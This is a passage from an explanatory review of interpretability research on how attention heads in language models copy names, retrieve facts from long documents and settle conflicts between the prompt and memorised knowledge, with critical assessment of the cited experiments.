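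Layer 20 is at a relative depth of 0.56, much earlier than the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small. Copying in Qwen3-8B therefore seems to start just past the middle of the network.

He and colleagues describe both groups as necessary and sufficient, but they use the words loosely. They call a group sufficient if it substantially raises success when it alone can attend to the name, and necessary if blocking it substantially lowers success. In the strict sense, both groups couldn't be necessary and sufficient, because if one were enough on its own, the model could do without the other. In the looser sense they can be, if each group supplies part of the signal and some prompts need more of it than others.

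The sufficiency results also come from favourable cases. He and colleagues first removed prompts where blocking the other words' attention to the name made the model produce a wrong name or ungrammatical text. They ran the window test on four of the five templates and only with single-token names. They also counted "Albert" as a success for "Einstein". The test therefore shows that late layers can pass on who the person is, at least on prompts where the model doesn't depend much on the surrounding words. It does not show that they can reproduce the exact name on their own.

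Older experiments suggest that the final group may not exist in every model. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, replaced the vectors at all earlier positions with random ones at a chosen layer. They tested three 32-layer models on questions about a paragraph that contains the answer. Llama2-7B performed as well as usual if the replacement came after layer 25 to 27, so it did not need access to the paragraph in its last few layers. Mistral-7B and Yi-6B stayed below their normal accuracy wherever the replacement was made. On questions about capital cities, which the models answer from parametric memory, all three tolerated random vectors in roughly the top 30% of layers. Copying an answer may thus require access to the prompt until a later layer than recalling one does, but the difference depends on the model.

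### What earlier attention contributes

The first half of Qwen3-8B recovered no names, but it still helps the later layers copy them. He and colleagues repeated the 10-layer test but let the layers outside the window attend to the name's position, which contained the wrong name. Success generally rose, especially for windows deep in the second half, and the dip around layer 24 disappeared, even though "Messi" now competed with "Einstein", which should have made the task harder.

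They interpret this to mean that early attention to a position helps later layers extract information from it, whichever name is there. For example, the early layers might mark the position as the place to find the answer. A less interesting explanation is that blocking attention altogether damages the model, and that attending to any name repairs some of the damage. The experiment cannot rule this out, because in every condition where the early layers get normal attention output, they can also attend to the relevant position.

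Evidence from another task makes the first explanation plausible. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave models lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loves what. They inserted the vector at the final position of one prompt into another prompt. In the critical test, the first prompt's answer was "cod", a word that did not occur in the second prompt.

Inserting the vector at around layer 18 of Gemma-2-2b-it did not make the model answer "cod", but inserting it one layer later did. At the earlier layer, the final position seems to have held a pointer to the answer, which had nothing to point to in a prompt without that word. By the next layer, the model had used the pointer to retrieve the word itself. A similar switch from pointer to answer occurred within a layer or two in all nine models tested, which had between 2 and 72 billion parameters.

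The pointer combines several kinds of information: the position of an entry in the list, the word that the question asks about, and the answer word itself. In a list of 20, position almost completely determined the answer for the first and last entries but accounted for only about 20% of answers for entries in the middle. To build the pointer, the model has to attend to the question before it retrieves anything. Blocking the final position's attention to the question's key word in layers 11 to 16 of Gemma-2-2b-it cut accuracy from 98% to 37%.

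If Qwen3-8B works similarly, testing which layers attend to the name will identify the layers that follow the pointer but miss the ones that create it. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads similarly influence where the name mover heads attend.

### The right person in the wrong words

In the window test, He and colleagues blocked the other words' attention to the name to close off a side route. They then tested this block alone, so the words after the name could not attend to it, but the final position could still attend to everything, including the name.

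In almost half of the cases, the model now identified the right person without copying the name exactly. It answered "George" for "Orwell" and "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". The prompt about Orwell doesn't contain "George", so the model must have used the prompt to identify the person and its parametric memory to supply the first name.

The friend and list templates had many worse failures. For example, when the name in the list was "Nobel", the model answered "Mouse". In these two templates, the late layers at the final position attended much less to the name than before, while in the other three their attention hardly changed. When He and colleagues restored each head's attention from the final position to its original level, almost every answer again identified the right person. The surrounding words in these two templates evidently help the final position find the name.

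The surrounding words need very little access to the name to do this. He and colleagues let them attend to the name in only two layers, trying layers 5–6, 12–13 and 19–20. Each pair substantially increased exact copying in both templates, and layers 5–6 helped the most overall. Those layers are at a relative depth of about 0.15, so exact copying also depends on something that other positions do much earlier than the final position reads the name.

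In these prompts, the surrounding words seem to direct attention without storing a copy of the name for the final position to read. When He and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to the name but let the surrounding words attend to it as usual, almost every answer was a wrong name or no name.

He and colleagues found a possible exception when they added a short description after the name, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein". The number of correct answers rose substantially, though most answers were still wrong. Descriptions that belonged to someone else did not help, and "a human" made little difference. They conclude that a description can store the name if it is accurate and closely associated with the person. They argue that the model could not have guessed the name, since "a physicist" also fits Newton. But Einstein is an obvious guess for a famous physicist, and guessing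 would also succeed more often with an accurate description than with a false or very general one. A prompt with the description but without the name would show how often guessing succeeds.

### Separate heads for words and meanings

The mistake of writing "George" for "Orwell" suggests that copying a word and copying its meaning are partly separate processes. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, had already found heads that specialise in each. They compare these heads to the two routes psychologists describe in human reading, sounding out letters and recognising whole words. People with deep dyslexia lose the ability to sound out letters and may read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

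To find heads that copy meaning, Feucht and colleagues used words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They built a prompt from a random sequence of tokens, then "waxwing", then the same random sequence again, so that "waxwing" was the natural continuation. They saved one head's output at the end of the repeated sequence and inserted it into a prompt whose first half was different, where nothing pointed to "waxwing". Then they supplied the "w" and measured how much more likely "ax" had become:

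concept-copying score = average over words of [*P*(second token, with the head's output inserted) − *P*(second token, without it)]

A head that copies one token at a time should promote "w" and have little effect on "ax". If "ax" becomes more likely, the head has probably copied the whole word. Feucht and colleagues also ran the same test on strings of random tokens. The largest effects were at most a third as big, so the heads are not simply copying several tokens in a row. To find heads that copy individual tokens, the researchers used random tokens and measured the effect on the next token.

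The two kinds are called concept induction heads and token induction heads, and few heads belong to both. When the next word to copy is "windowpane", token heads attend to its first token in the prompt, while concept heads attend to its last token, where the model has combined the tokens into a meaning.

Feucht and colleagues ablated the highest-scoring heads in four base models by replacing their outputs with averages over unrelated documents. Each prompt gave a list of ten words and then a second list for the model to complete, for example with translations or exact copies. In Llama-2-7b, ablating concept heads impaired translation, synonyms and antonyms but not literal copying. Ablating token heads destroyed the copying of nonsense strings but did not affect the tasks that depend on meaning. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, since it can use either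 kind of head to copy them.

Removing 32 token heads also made Llama-2-7b paraphrase sentences that it would otherwise have repeated word for word. For example, it replaced "in many cases" with "many times" and dropped the phrase "not without pleasure". When asked to copy a short Python loop, Llama-3-8b wrote an equivalent one-line expression.

The two kinds of head are less distinct in the other models. Removing concept heads from OLMo-2-7b also hurt its copying of nonsense. Removing token heads from Pythia-6.9b also hurt its performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues are unsure why, but they note that Pythia was trained on far fewer tokens than the other models (0.3 trillion against at least 2 trillion), so the two routes may not have fully separated. The distinction was also weaker for single-token words in Llama-2-7b, which matters for the comparison with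 Qwen3-8B because half of He and colleagues' names are single tokens.

Feucht and colleagues found more direct evidence that concept heads carry meaning. They took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7b was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child", so the inserted outputs had changed the word's meaning without changing its language, which came from the rest of the model.

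The weights of these heads can also show what meaning a vector contains. Feucht and colleagues add the combined value and output matrices of the top concept heads and apply the sum to any vector in the residual stream. On the paper's website, they show that the vector for "cardinals" yields words about sports, Catholicism or birds, depending on the prompt. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) does the same with token heads to extract a word's written form.

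He and colleagues got similar behaviour from Qwen3-8B by blocking attention to the name, without removing any heads. Perhaps exact copying relies on the surrounding words more than conceptual copying does. But He and colleagues did not check whether heads like those in Llama were responsible, and the layers in the two models do not match well. Feucht and colleagues found concept heads mostly in the early-to-middle layers and token heads scattered more widely, often late. The strongest concept head in Llama-2-7b is in layer 14 of 32, a relative depth of 0.44. In Qwen3-8B, no window of layers in the first half was enough to identify the person, even in other words. The difference may come from the models or the tasks, and ablating both kinds of heads in Qwen3-8B would help settle which.

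An experiment in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) helps explain why a model might keep the person but lose the name. The researchers trained a short prompt that made the model write out a name from the vector at its last token. Phi-2 reproduced the exact name 64% of the time from the vector alone and 93% of the time when it could also attend to the original text. Wrong answers were usually close in meaning. The vector at one position can therefore identify a person without containing the full spelling, which the model can get from the prompt.

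Morand and colleagues also found that names common in training text are easier to reconstruct, and that frequency matters more than the number of tokens. All of the people in He and colleagues' experiment are famous, from Aristotle to Taylor Swift, so the model could usually recall another form of the name from memory. It would have no other form to recall for someone like Marek Dobos, so if exact copying failed, it would probably fail to produce the name in any form.

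## Retrieval heads in long documents

The prompts in He and colleagues' experiments are about 20 words long, but a contract or research paper can run to tens of thousands of tokens. A model that answers a question from such a document has to find a single relevant sentence among many irrelevant ones. The standard test of this ability is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The experimenter inserts one sentence (the needle) somewhere in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers.

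In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2025), Wu, Wang and colleagues used this test to look for the heads that do the copying. One of their needles is a tip for visitors to San Francisco, who should have a sandwich in Dolores Park. They checked by hand that the models could not answer the questions from parametric memory, so a correct answer had to come from the prompt.

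### The retrieval score

Wu and colleagues give a head credit for a generated token if two conditions hold. The position that the head attends to most must lie in the needle, and the token at that position must be the one that the model is generating. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle that earns credit:

retrieval score = needle tokens that earn credit / all tokens in the needle

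Suppose the needle is "Dobos keeps bees in Ghent", with one token per word, and the model repeats it in full. One head behaves like this:

| Token generated | Where the head attends most | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Dobos | The first token of the prompt | No |
| keeps | "keeps" in the needle | Yes |
| bees | "bees" in the needle | Yes |
| in | "in" elsewhere in the document | No |
| Ghent | "Ghent" in the needle | Yes |

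The head's score on this test is 3/5, or 0.6. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and 10 positions in the text. They classified any head with an average above 0.1 as a retrieval head.

The score records only which token receives the most attention. A head that puts 0.9 of its attention on "Ghent" gets the same credit as one that puts 0.1 there and less on every other token. The score also doesn't measure what the head writes. Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small could therefore get credit even though it suppresses copying, because it attends to a word that the model is about to repeat and lowers that word's logit.

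### How many heads retrieve, and where they are

Wu and colleagues found retrieval heads in every model they tested. The models came from the Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families. All had between 6 and 34 billion parameters except Mixtral, which is larger but uses only some of its parameters for each token. In each model, between 45% and 73% of the heads had a retrieval score of exactly zero. Only 3% to 6% had a score above 0.1, and fewer than 1% had a score above 0.5.

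The paper reports that less than 5% of heads are retrieval heads, but the share depends on the model and the detector. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* uses a simpler detector, which checks only whether a head's strongest attention falls on the needle when the model begins its answer. With the same threshold of 0.1, it finds 4.1% of heads in Llama-2-7B and 8.5% in OLMo-2-7B.

Retrieval heads already exist in base models. Wu and colleagues compared retrieval scores head by head between base models and models derived from them. The correlation was 0.84 between Llama-2-7B and a version with further training on long texts, 0.87 between Qwen1.5-14B and its chat version, and 0.91 between Mistral-7B and Mixtral, which was probably built from it. Mostly the same heads therefore did the copying after chat training. Correlations between different families were close to zero, but this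 means little, because heads at the same position in different families have no reason to correspond.

The strongest of these heads are not especially late. In Llama-2-7B-80K, the long-text version, the heads that Wu and colleagues label are in layers 6 to 19 of 32, a relative depth of 0.19 to 0.59. In Yi-6B-200K they are in layers 11 to 23 of 32, or 0.34 to 0.72. A head in layer 6 can get full credit on the retrieval score for attending to the right word, even though this happens long before the model produces a prediction.

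Some heads are active whatever the needle is about. Twelve heads in Llama-2-7B-80K and 36 in Yi-6B-200K copied at least one token in every context tested, while weaker heads responded only to particular phrases, such as the one about the sandwich. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked this variation from token to token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads met the two conditions at each step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads met them at least once.

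Lin and colleagues argue that a fixed list of retrieval heads misses much of this activity. They measured the overlap between the heads active at each step and the 20 heads with the highest average scores, and found it was 0.35, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. It fell to 0.12 when they extended the list to 100 heads. This fall suggests that there is a larger fixed pool, although they take it as evidence against one. With 13 active heads, the overlap with a list of 100 cannot exceed 0.13, so nearly all the active heads must have been on the longer list. Llama-3.1-8B seems to use a different dozen or so heads for each token, mostly from a pool of about 100.

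### What happens when experimenters mask the heads

In Llama-2-7B-80K, masking the top 20 retrieval heads (removing their output) lowered the needle-in-a-haystack score to 63.6 out of 100, while masking 20 random heads left it at 94.7. With 50 retrieval heads masked, all three models in this comparison scored below 50.

The errors changed as more retrieval heads were masked. At first the model gave only part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not Dolores Park. Later it invented answers, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge, in fluent sentences. Unmasked models also sometimes invented an answer. In those cases, their retrieval heads mostly attended to the first tokens of the prompt, where heads tend to put surplus attention.

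In newer models, masking retrieval heads also harms recall more than masking random heads. "Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?" uses a random five-character passphrase as the needle, which no model could know or guess. Masking 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B reduced exact recall from 100% to zero, and masking 58 in Qwen2.5-7B reduced it to 58%. Masking the same number of random heads had no effect in either model.

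Lin and colleagues found that masking the heads active at each step did far more damage than masking the same number from a fixed list. The comparison favours the step-by-step method because it first runs the model normally to see which heads attend to the token the model is about to produce. Other heads, including several from the fixed top 20, became active in place of the masked ones, but accuracy still fell to zero when 20 active heads were masked.

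Wu and colleagues tested whether retrieval heads matter outside the needle test by masking them in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which has 1,024 heads, and running the model on other tasks. They wrote questions about recent news articles, which the model could not have memorised. They also used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model answered these two either directly or after writing out its reasoning (chain-of-thought). The table gives accuracy in percent for GSM8K and MMLU, and word overlap with the right answer for the news questions.

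| Task | No masking | 50 retrieval heads | 100 retrieval heads | 50 random heads | 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | 55.7 | 47.5 | 32.3 | 56.7 | 55.4 |
| GSM8K, with reasoning | 45.1 | 22.1 | 2.0 | 34.4 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K, answer only | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| MMLU, with reasoning | 43.6 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 37.6 | 29.3 |
| MMLU, answer only | 57.0 | 57.2 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 54.2 |

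The result is clearest on the news questions because masking random heads had almost no effect there. Wu and colleagues also conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning depends on retrieval heads, because each step must refer to the question and to earlier steps. With 100 heads masked, the model replaced prices stated in the problem with made-up ones and got wrong how often a runner trained.

The evidence on reasoning is weaker than the evidence on news questions. Masking 100 random heads more than halved accuracy on GSM8K, so much of the damage comes from removing any heads. Long answers may also give a damaged model more chances to go wrong. Without reasoning, the model solved only 2.5% of the GSM8K problems before masking, so masking could hardly make it worse. On a third task, MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, scores with reasoning were low throughout and changed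 little. The direct answers to MMLU are a better control. They depend mostly on parametric memory, and masking retrieval heads hurt them no more than masking random ones.

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, also tested the importance of retrieval heads by training models on pairs of answers to ordinary user requests. The intact model wrote one answer in each pair, the same model with its retrieval heads masked wrote the other, and the model was trained to prefer the first. At 128,000 tokens, this training raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on a set of long-document tasks from 46.4 to 48.7, and its score for answers with citations from 3.1 to 5.3. Masking random heads instead raised the average only to 47.0, so about a quarter of the gain did not depend on choosing retrieval heads. Qwen3-8B gained less, and at 128,000 tokens masking random heads worked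 slightly better than masking retrieval heads. Ma and Okazaki attribute this to Qwen3's retrieval scores being spread over more heads.

### Scoring what a head writes

Wu and colleagues say that retrieval heads also help models paraphrase, but they support this with only a few examples of garbled output after masking. Their score cannot identify heads that use the meaning of a passage without repeating the word they attend to. Other detectors relax the requirement for a matching word. *DySCO* (2026), for instance, adds up each head's attention to relevant text in realistic tasks, but this still measures only what the head attends to.

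*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) tested the problem on NoLiMa, a version of the needle test in which the question and the needle share few words. For example, the document might mention that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question ask which character has been to Helsinki. To answer, the model has to know that Kiasma is in Helsinki. A head could attend to "Kiasma" and raise the logit of "Yuki", but this would not count towards its retrieval score, because the two words differ. The highest retrieval score of any head was 0.97 on the ordinary needle test and only 0.03 on NoLiMa.

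Their alternative, called LOCOS, measures how much a head's output raises the logit of the right answer. For answer token *t*, the contribution from position *j* is

φⱼ = *aⱼ* (*uₜ* · *M* *xⱼ*)

This is one position's share of the head's direct contribution (attention weight times what the head writes toward *t*), without the final scale factor. LOCOS then compares the needle with the rest of the document:

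LOCOS score = Σ φⱼ over the needle − *n* / (*N* − *n*) × Σ φⱼ over the rest

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the needle and *N* is the number in the whole text. The fraction scales the second sum down to what an average stretch of *n* tokens would contribute. A head that raises the logit of "Yuki" whichever tokens it attends to therefore scores about zero. The final score is an average over all correct answer tokens.

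Gema and colleagues illustrate this with a 12-token needle in a text of 3,000 tokens. A head puts only 0.08 of its attention on "Kiasma", but that position adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki". The needle as a whole contributes 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3. The score is the needle's contribution minus that of 12 average tokens from the rest of the text, 4.7 − (12/2,988 × 58.3), or about 4.5. Another head might put 0.30 of its attention on the same word but score zero because it writes nothing that affects "Yuki".

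The method was tested on six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Ablating a head meant replacing its query with an average one, so that where it attended no longer depended on the question. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the 50 heads with the highest LOCOS scores reduced the NoLiMa score from 0.401 to zero. Ablating the 50 heads with the highest retrieval scores reduced it only to 0.292, and ablating random heads made little difference.

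This result could be circular, because LOCOS selects heads that raise the logit of the right answer, and removing them is bound to lower it. Gema and colleagues therefore also ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which contribute strongly to the answer but mostly from outside the needle. Performance stayed close to normal, so the source of a head's contribution matters as well as its size.

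A second control weakens the case that measuring what a head writes is essential. Gema and colleagues kept the comparison between the needle and the rest of the text but replaced φⱼ with the attention weight alone. Ablating the 50 heads selected this way reduced the Qwen3-8B score to 0.148, so much of the advantage over the retrieval score came from dropping the word match and comparing regions of the text. LOCOS did clearly better than attention alone in three of the six models and about equally well in two. In Gemma-3-27B, attention alone did better once at least 20 heads were ablated.

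The heads also matter on tasks that Gema and colleagues did not use to find them. In BABILong, the model reads a long story with a series of events hidden in it and answers questions such as where a football is after several people have carried it around. Copying a place name is not enough, because the story mentions every place many times. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads reduced accuracy on BABILong from 0.62 to 0.20 and on MuSiQue from 0.55 to 0.08.

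Results in the other models were mixed. Across six models and two tasks, ablating LOCOS heads caused the largest drop in performance in six of the 12 cases. On MuSiQue, ablating heads with high retrieval scores lowered performance more than ablating LOCOS heads did in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B. On BABILong, ablating heads with high retrieval scores slightly raised accuracy in three models, while ablating LOCOS heads lowered it in all six. MuSiQue may depend more on copying names exactly, and BABILong more on following the meaning of the story.

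To check that the ablation had not just damaged the models, Gema and colleagues asked short questions that required no document. These covered which country a city is in, popular facts such as who someone's mother was, and sums such as 47 + 23. Accuracy stayed near normal. The model has to take the numbers in a sum from the prompt, so the LOCOS heads can't be necessary for every use of the prompt. They may matter mainly when the relevant words are hard to find.

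NoLiMa does not fully separate copying from using meaning either. In the Kiasma example, the name "Yuki" is in the document, and a head could copy it once other heads had identified the right sentence. Ablating the LOCOS heads also impaired performance on the ordinary needle test in five of the six models, though less severely. These heads probably include both some that copy words and some that transform what they read.

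By this measure, retrieval seems to happen in much later layers than it did in Llama-2. Gema and colleagues located the ten highest-scoring groups of heads (heads in a group share keys and values) in each model. In Qwen3-8B, they were in layers 29 to 34 of 36, a relative depth of 0.81 to 0.94. These layers fall within the final group of layers that could copy a name on their own in He and colleagues' experiments. The range was wider in OLMo-3.1-32B, from layer 27 to layer 57 of 64, and in Gemma-3-12B it ran from the first layer to the last.

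LOCOS favours late layers because it measures a direct effect. Gema and colleagues acknowledge this, and they checked two models with activation patching. In Qwen3-8B, the ten most important heads were in layers 22 to 35, mostly in the last three, so the late position isn't just a product of the scoring method. However, only two of those ten heads were also in the LOCOS top ten. The original retrieval score's results vary by model, and in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B it also found mostly late heads, along with some in early and middle layers.

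### Reading the question and fetching the answer

A model that answers from a document has to work out what the question asks for and find the answer. In 2025, another group of researchers separated these two tasks by tracing an answer's logit backward through the network and assigning each head a share of it. The shares include contributions that pass through later layers, so this method is less biased toward the end of the network than LOCOS.

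The researchers traced answers under two conditions. In the first, the prompt contained a document with a false statement, such as that Mike Tyson was a firefighter, and the model gave the false answer. In the second, there was no document and the model answered correctly from memory. The researchers subtracted each head's average share in the second condition from its share in the first. The 100 heads with the highest results are in-context heads, which contribute mainly when the answer comes from the prompt. The 100 with the lowest are recall heads, which the researchers call parametric heads.

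In the resulting maps of three instruction-tuned models (Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), in-context heads form a band in the middle layers, with recall heads before and after it. The researchers suggest that the early recall heads add background knowledge about the words in the prompt, which the in-context heads then use.

They next divided the heads by what the heads attend to. Task heads contribute mostly by attending to the question, and retrieval heads mostly by attending to the answer in the document. Task heads contribute most in the middle layers, and retrieval heads somewhat deeper. GPT-2 Medium has a similar order on a much simpler task, where content-gatherer heads attend to the question before mover heads copy a colour.

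Two interventions support the division. In the first, the researchers gave models a short biography followed by a question, such as where the person had studied. They saved the outputs of 40 task heads, doubled or tripled them, and inserted them while the models processed another person's biography with no question. The models answered the missing question 88% to 95% of the time, compared with 8% to 18% when the outputs came from random heads. The inserted outputs therefore carried the question without the first person's answer.

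In the second experiment, the researchers placed the title of a famous poem in the middle of a biography, where it made no sense, and forced 30 or 40 retrieval heads to attend to it. The models wrote the title 87% to 97% of the time, compared with 4% to 16% when the researchers used random heads instead. This shows that retrieval heads can copy almost anything they attend to, but not what determines where they normally attend, because the researchers increased the attention scores about a thousandfold.

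A simple classifier trained on the outputs of the retrieval heads could usually predict whether the model was about to answer from the document or from its memory. When the answer came from the document, the heads' attention identified the exact source word in 84% to 97% of cases.

Ablating 20 in-context heads impaired answers from documents about as much as ablating 100 heads with high retrieval scores. Ablating the in-context heads also impaired answers to questions asked without a document. This may be because many of them read the question, which the model needs with or without a document. A head can therefore be important for answering from a document without carrying the document's content.

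### What retrieval requires

Some experiments in 2026 changed the information available to attention heads. Most current models represent word order with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that depends on position. Some pairs rotate quickly, which helps a head distinguish neighbouring words. Others rotate so slowly that a query and a key can still match across thousands of tokens.

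"Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?" reports that zeroing the 16 slowest-rotating of the 128 numbers in each query and key of OLMo-2-7B's 30 strongest retrieval heads reduced recall from 100% to 88.5%. Zeroing the slowest 32 reduced it to 17.5%, while zeroing 32 random numbers left it at 98%. Zeroing the slowest 16 in other heads in the same layers had no effect, and zeroing them in the retrieval heads barely affected the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Recall fell in all five models tested, although in Qwen2.5-7B ordinary prediction also became noticeably worse.

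These results suggest that retrieval heads use the part of the query that changes least with distance to find distant text. The results do not depend on exactly which heads count as retrieval heads. A stricter detector measures attention to the needle throughout the answer. It agreed with the simpler detector on only 22% of the retrieval heads in Qwen2.5-7B, but removing the slow numbers from the heads it selected also destroyed recall.

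The width of each head also affects retrieval. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compares models of the same size with either many narrow heads or fewer wide ones. The models with wide heads retrieved better from long texts. They had about as many retrieval heads as the others despite having fewer heads in total, so retrieval heads made up a larger share of the network.

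Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, built a copying component directly into the model. It sits after the last layer, compares the final vector at the current position with those at all earlier positions, and assigns a probability to copying each earlier token. The model mixes these with its ordinary predictions:

*P*(token) = (1 − λ) × *P*(token from the usual output) + λ × *P*(token copied from the prompt)

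The model sets λ anew for each token. It learns when to copy from ordinary next-word training, with no examples labelled as copying.

The most striking results came from a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose attention heads could attend only 256 tokens back in each layer. The new component raised its average score on a needle test from 14.3% to 99.4% across texts of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. A model with unrestricted attention improved only from 49.7% to 54.8%, so being able to attend to the whole text does not guarantee good retrieval.

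In another experiment, Godey and Artzi fine-tuned the models to answer questions when the ordinary attention heads had no access to the documents. The models processed each document separately, and the question could reach it only through the copying component. With five irrelevant documents mixed in, the models kept 90% to 97% of their normal accuracy. Ordinary models that could access the documents only through their last attention layer did no better than a model that was not given them.

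A single copying step at the end can be enough to retrieve an answer if the model has trained with it from the start. Standard models lack this component and have to learn to copy using attention heads. In a test with repeated random tokens, the models with the copying component had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the standard models, and copied more accurately.

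## Heads and feed-forward blocks when the context contradicts memory

In most retrieval tests, only the prompt contains the answer. In a knowledge conflict, the model has two possible answers, and a component can affect the outcome by supporting one or weakening the other. The standard test is a short prompt that states something false, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asks for the capital of Poland. The context supports "London", while the model's parametric memory supports "Warsaw". A user writing an alternate history wants "London", but a user whose search tool has returned a bad web page wants "Warsaw".

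### Scaling a single head

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired each country with the capitals of other countries to make 62,992 prompts of this form. Pythia and GPT-2 models were more likely to answer from memory when the country was common in the training text, and larger models (up to 2.8 billion parameters) answered from memory more often than smaller ones. The models were also less likely to repeat the city in the prompt if it was common, such as Beijing, than if it was rare, such as Palikir.

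To find the heads that influence whether the model answers from memory ("Warsaw") or from the context ("London"), Yu and colleagues computed each head's direct contribution to the logit of "Warsaw" and subtracted its direct contribution to that of "London". They used 200 prompts, half of which the model had answered from memory. A head that consistently contributes more to "Warsaw" is a memory head, and one that consistently contributes more to "London" is a context head. In Pythia-1.4B, the memory head they chose is 15.7, at a relative depth of 0.63, and the context head is in layer 19, at 0.79.

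They then multiplied each head's value vectors by a constant. A constant of 0 removes the head's output, and a negative constant reverses it. Without intervention, Pythia-1.4B gave the context's answer 26% of the time and the remembered answer 43% of the time. Multiplying the output of head 15.7 by −0.7 raised context answers to 86% and cut memory answers to 4%. It also removed the effect of how common the country was.

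This is a large effect for one head out of 384, but reversing a head is a stronger intervention than removing it. If head 15.7 normally gives "Warsaw" a lead of 2 logits, ablating the head takes away 2. Multiplying its output by −0.7 takes away 3.4, because the head's contribution changes from 2 to −1.4. The experiment shows this head can determine the answer, but it exaggerates how much the model normally depends on the head.

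Getting the model to answer from memory was harder. Strengthening head 15.7 raised the share of memory answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough, since feed-forward blocks store much of a model's memory.

Head 15.7 also seems to be specific to geography. When the researchers converted the main directions in which it writes into words, many of the words were related to places. On CounterFact, a dataset of facts about many subjects, the same scaling reduced both kinds of answer and produced more invalid ones. A head that favours memory for capital cities may therefore not help with a question about who makes a phone.

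### Favouring the fact by suppressing the false answer

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, asked where in the network one answer overtakes the other. Their prompts state a false sentence, then repeat it without its last word. In this format, the running example would be "Redefine: The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is". GPT-2 small repeated the false answer in 96% of 10,000 such prompts on many subjects.

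The first five layers of GPT-2 small contributed almost nothing to the difference between the two answers. In later layers, the attention blocks contributed more than the feed-forward blocks. The heads that most strongly promoted the false answer included 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the three name movers that copy "Mary" in the name task.

The two heads that most strongly favoured the true answer were the negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, which supplied about 70% of the total contribution in the fact's favour. Both attend mainly to the false answer and lower its logit, and they do little to raise the true one. In the Poland prompt, such a head would increase the lead of "Warsaw" over "London" without recalling anything about Poland. Yu and colleagues' analysis would still count it as a memory head, because the difference between the two logits cannot distinguish recall from suppression.

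When Ortu and colleagues removed both heads, the share of true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. When they instead multiplied the two heads' attention to the false answer by five, the share rose to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%. They made the change after the softmax, so an attention weight of 0.5 became 2.5, a value that never occurs in normal operation.

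Heads that copy from the prompt can also help the model recall facts. According to *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), head 10.0 in GPT-2 small also helps the model name capitals when the prompt contains no false statement, by passing the country's name to the final position. Merullo and colleagues found a similar overlap between copying and recall in GPT-2 Medium.

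### What a replication changed

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated these experiments and confirmed the suppression result in both models. They also found that GPT-2 small gave the true answer as its top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000 base sentences, so many of the prompts may not have conflicted with the model's memory. The main results still held after they removed the prompts for which the true answer was not the top prediction.

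Another problem is that the model could copy many of the true answers from the prompt instead of recalling them from memory. More than half of the prompts for GPT-2 small concern cars or computers, and in most of these the model must name the company that makes a product whose name begins with the company's name, such as the Honda Aviator. When Dotsinski and colleagues repeated the fivefold increase in attention, the true answer won more often than the false one in only three subject areas: cars, computers, and internet and telecoms. The model can't copy the true answer from the Poland prompt, because "Warsaw" does not appear in it.

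They also replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" GPT-2 small gave the true answer 50% of the time without any change to its heads, compared with 5% for the original format. The two sets of prompts were not identical, but the difference in accuracy is as large as the effect of the intervention, so repeating the sentence evidently encourages copying.

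When the intervention was also applied to the questions, true answers outnumbered false ones by 2,751 to 175, but about 1,400 of the 4,329 prompts received some other answer. As a share of all prompts, true answers rose only from 50% to 64%. Suppression is limited because making "London" less likely leads the model to output the next most likely word, which may not be "Warsaw".

The method worked poorly on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. Turning off its strongest context head, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the fact, raised the share of true answers from 15% to at most 22%. Either more heads influence the choice between context and memory in this model, or measuring direct contributions misses the important heads.

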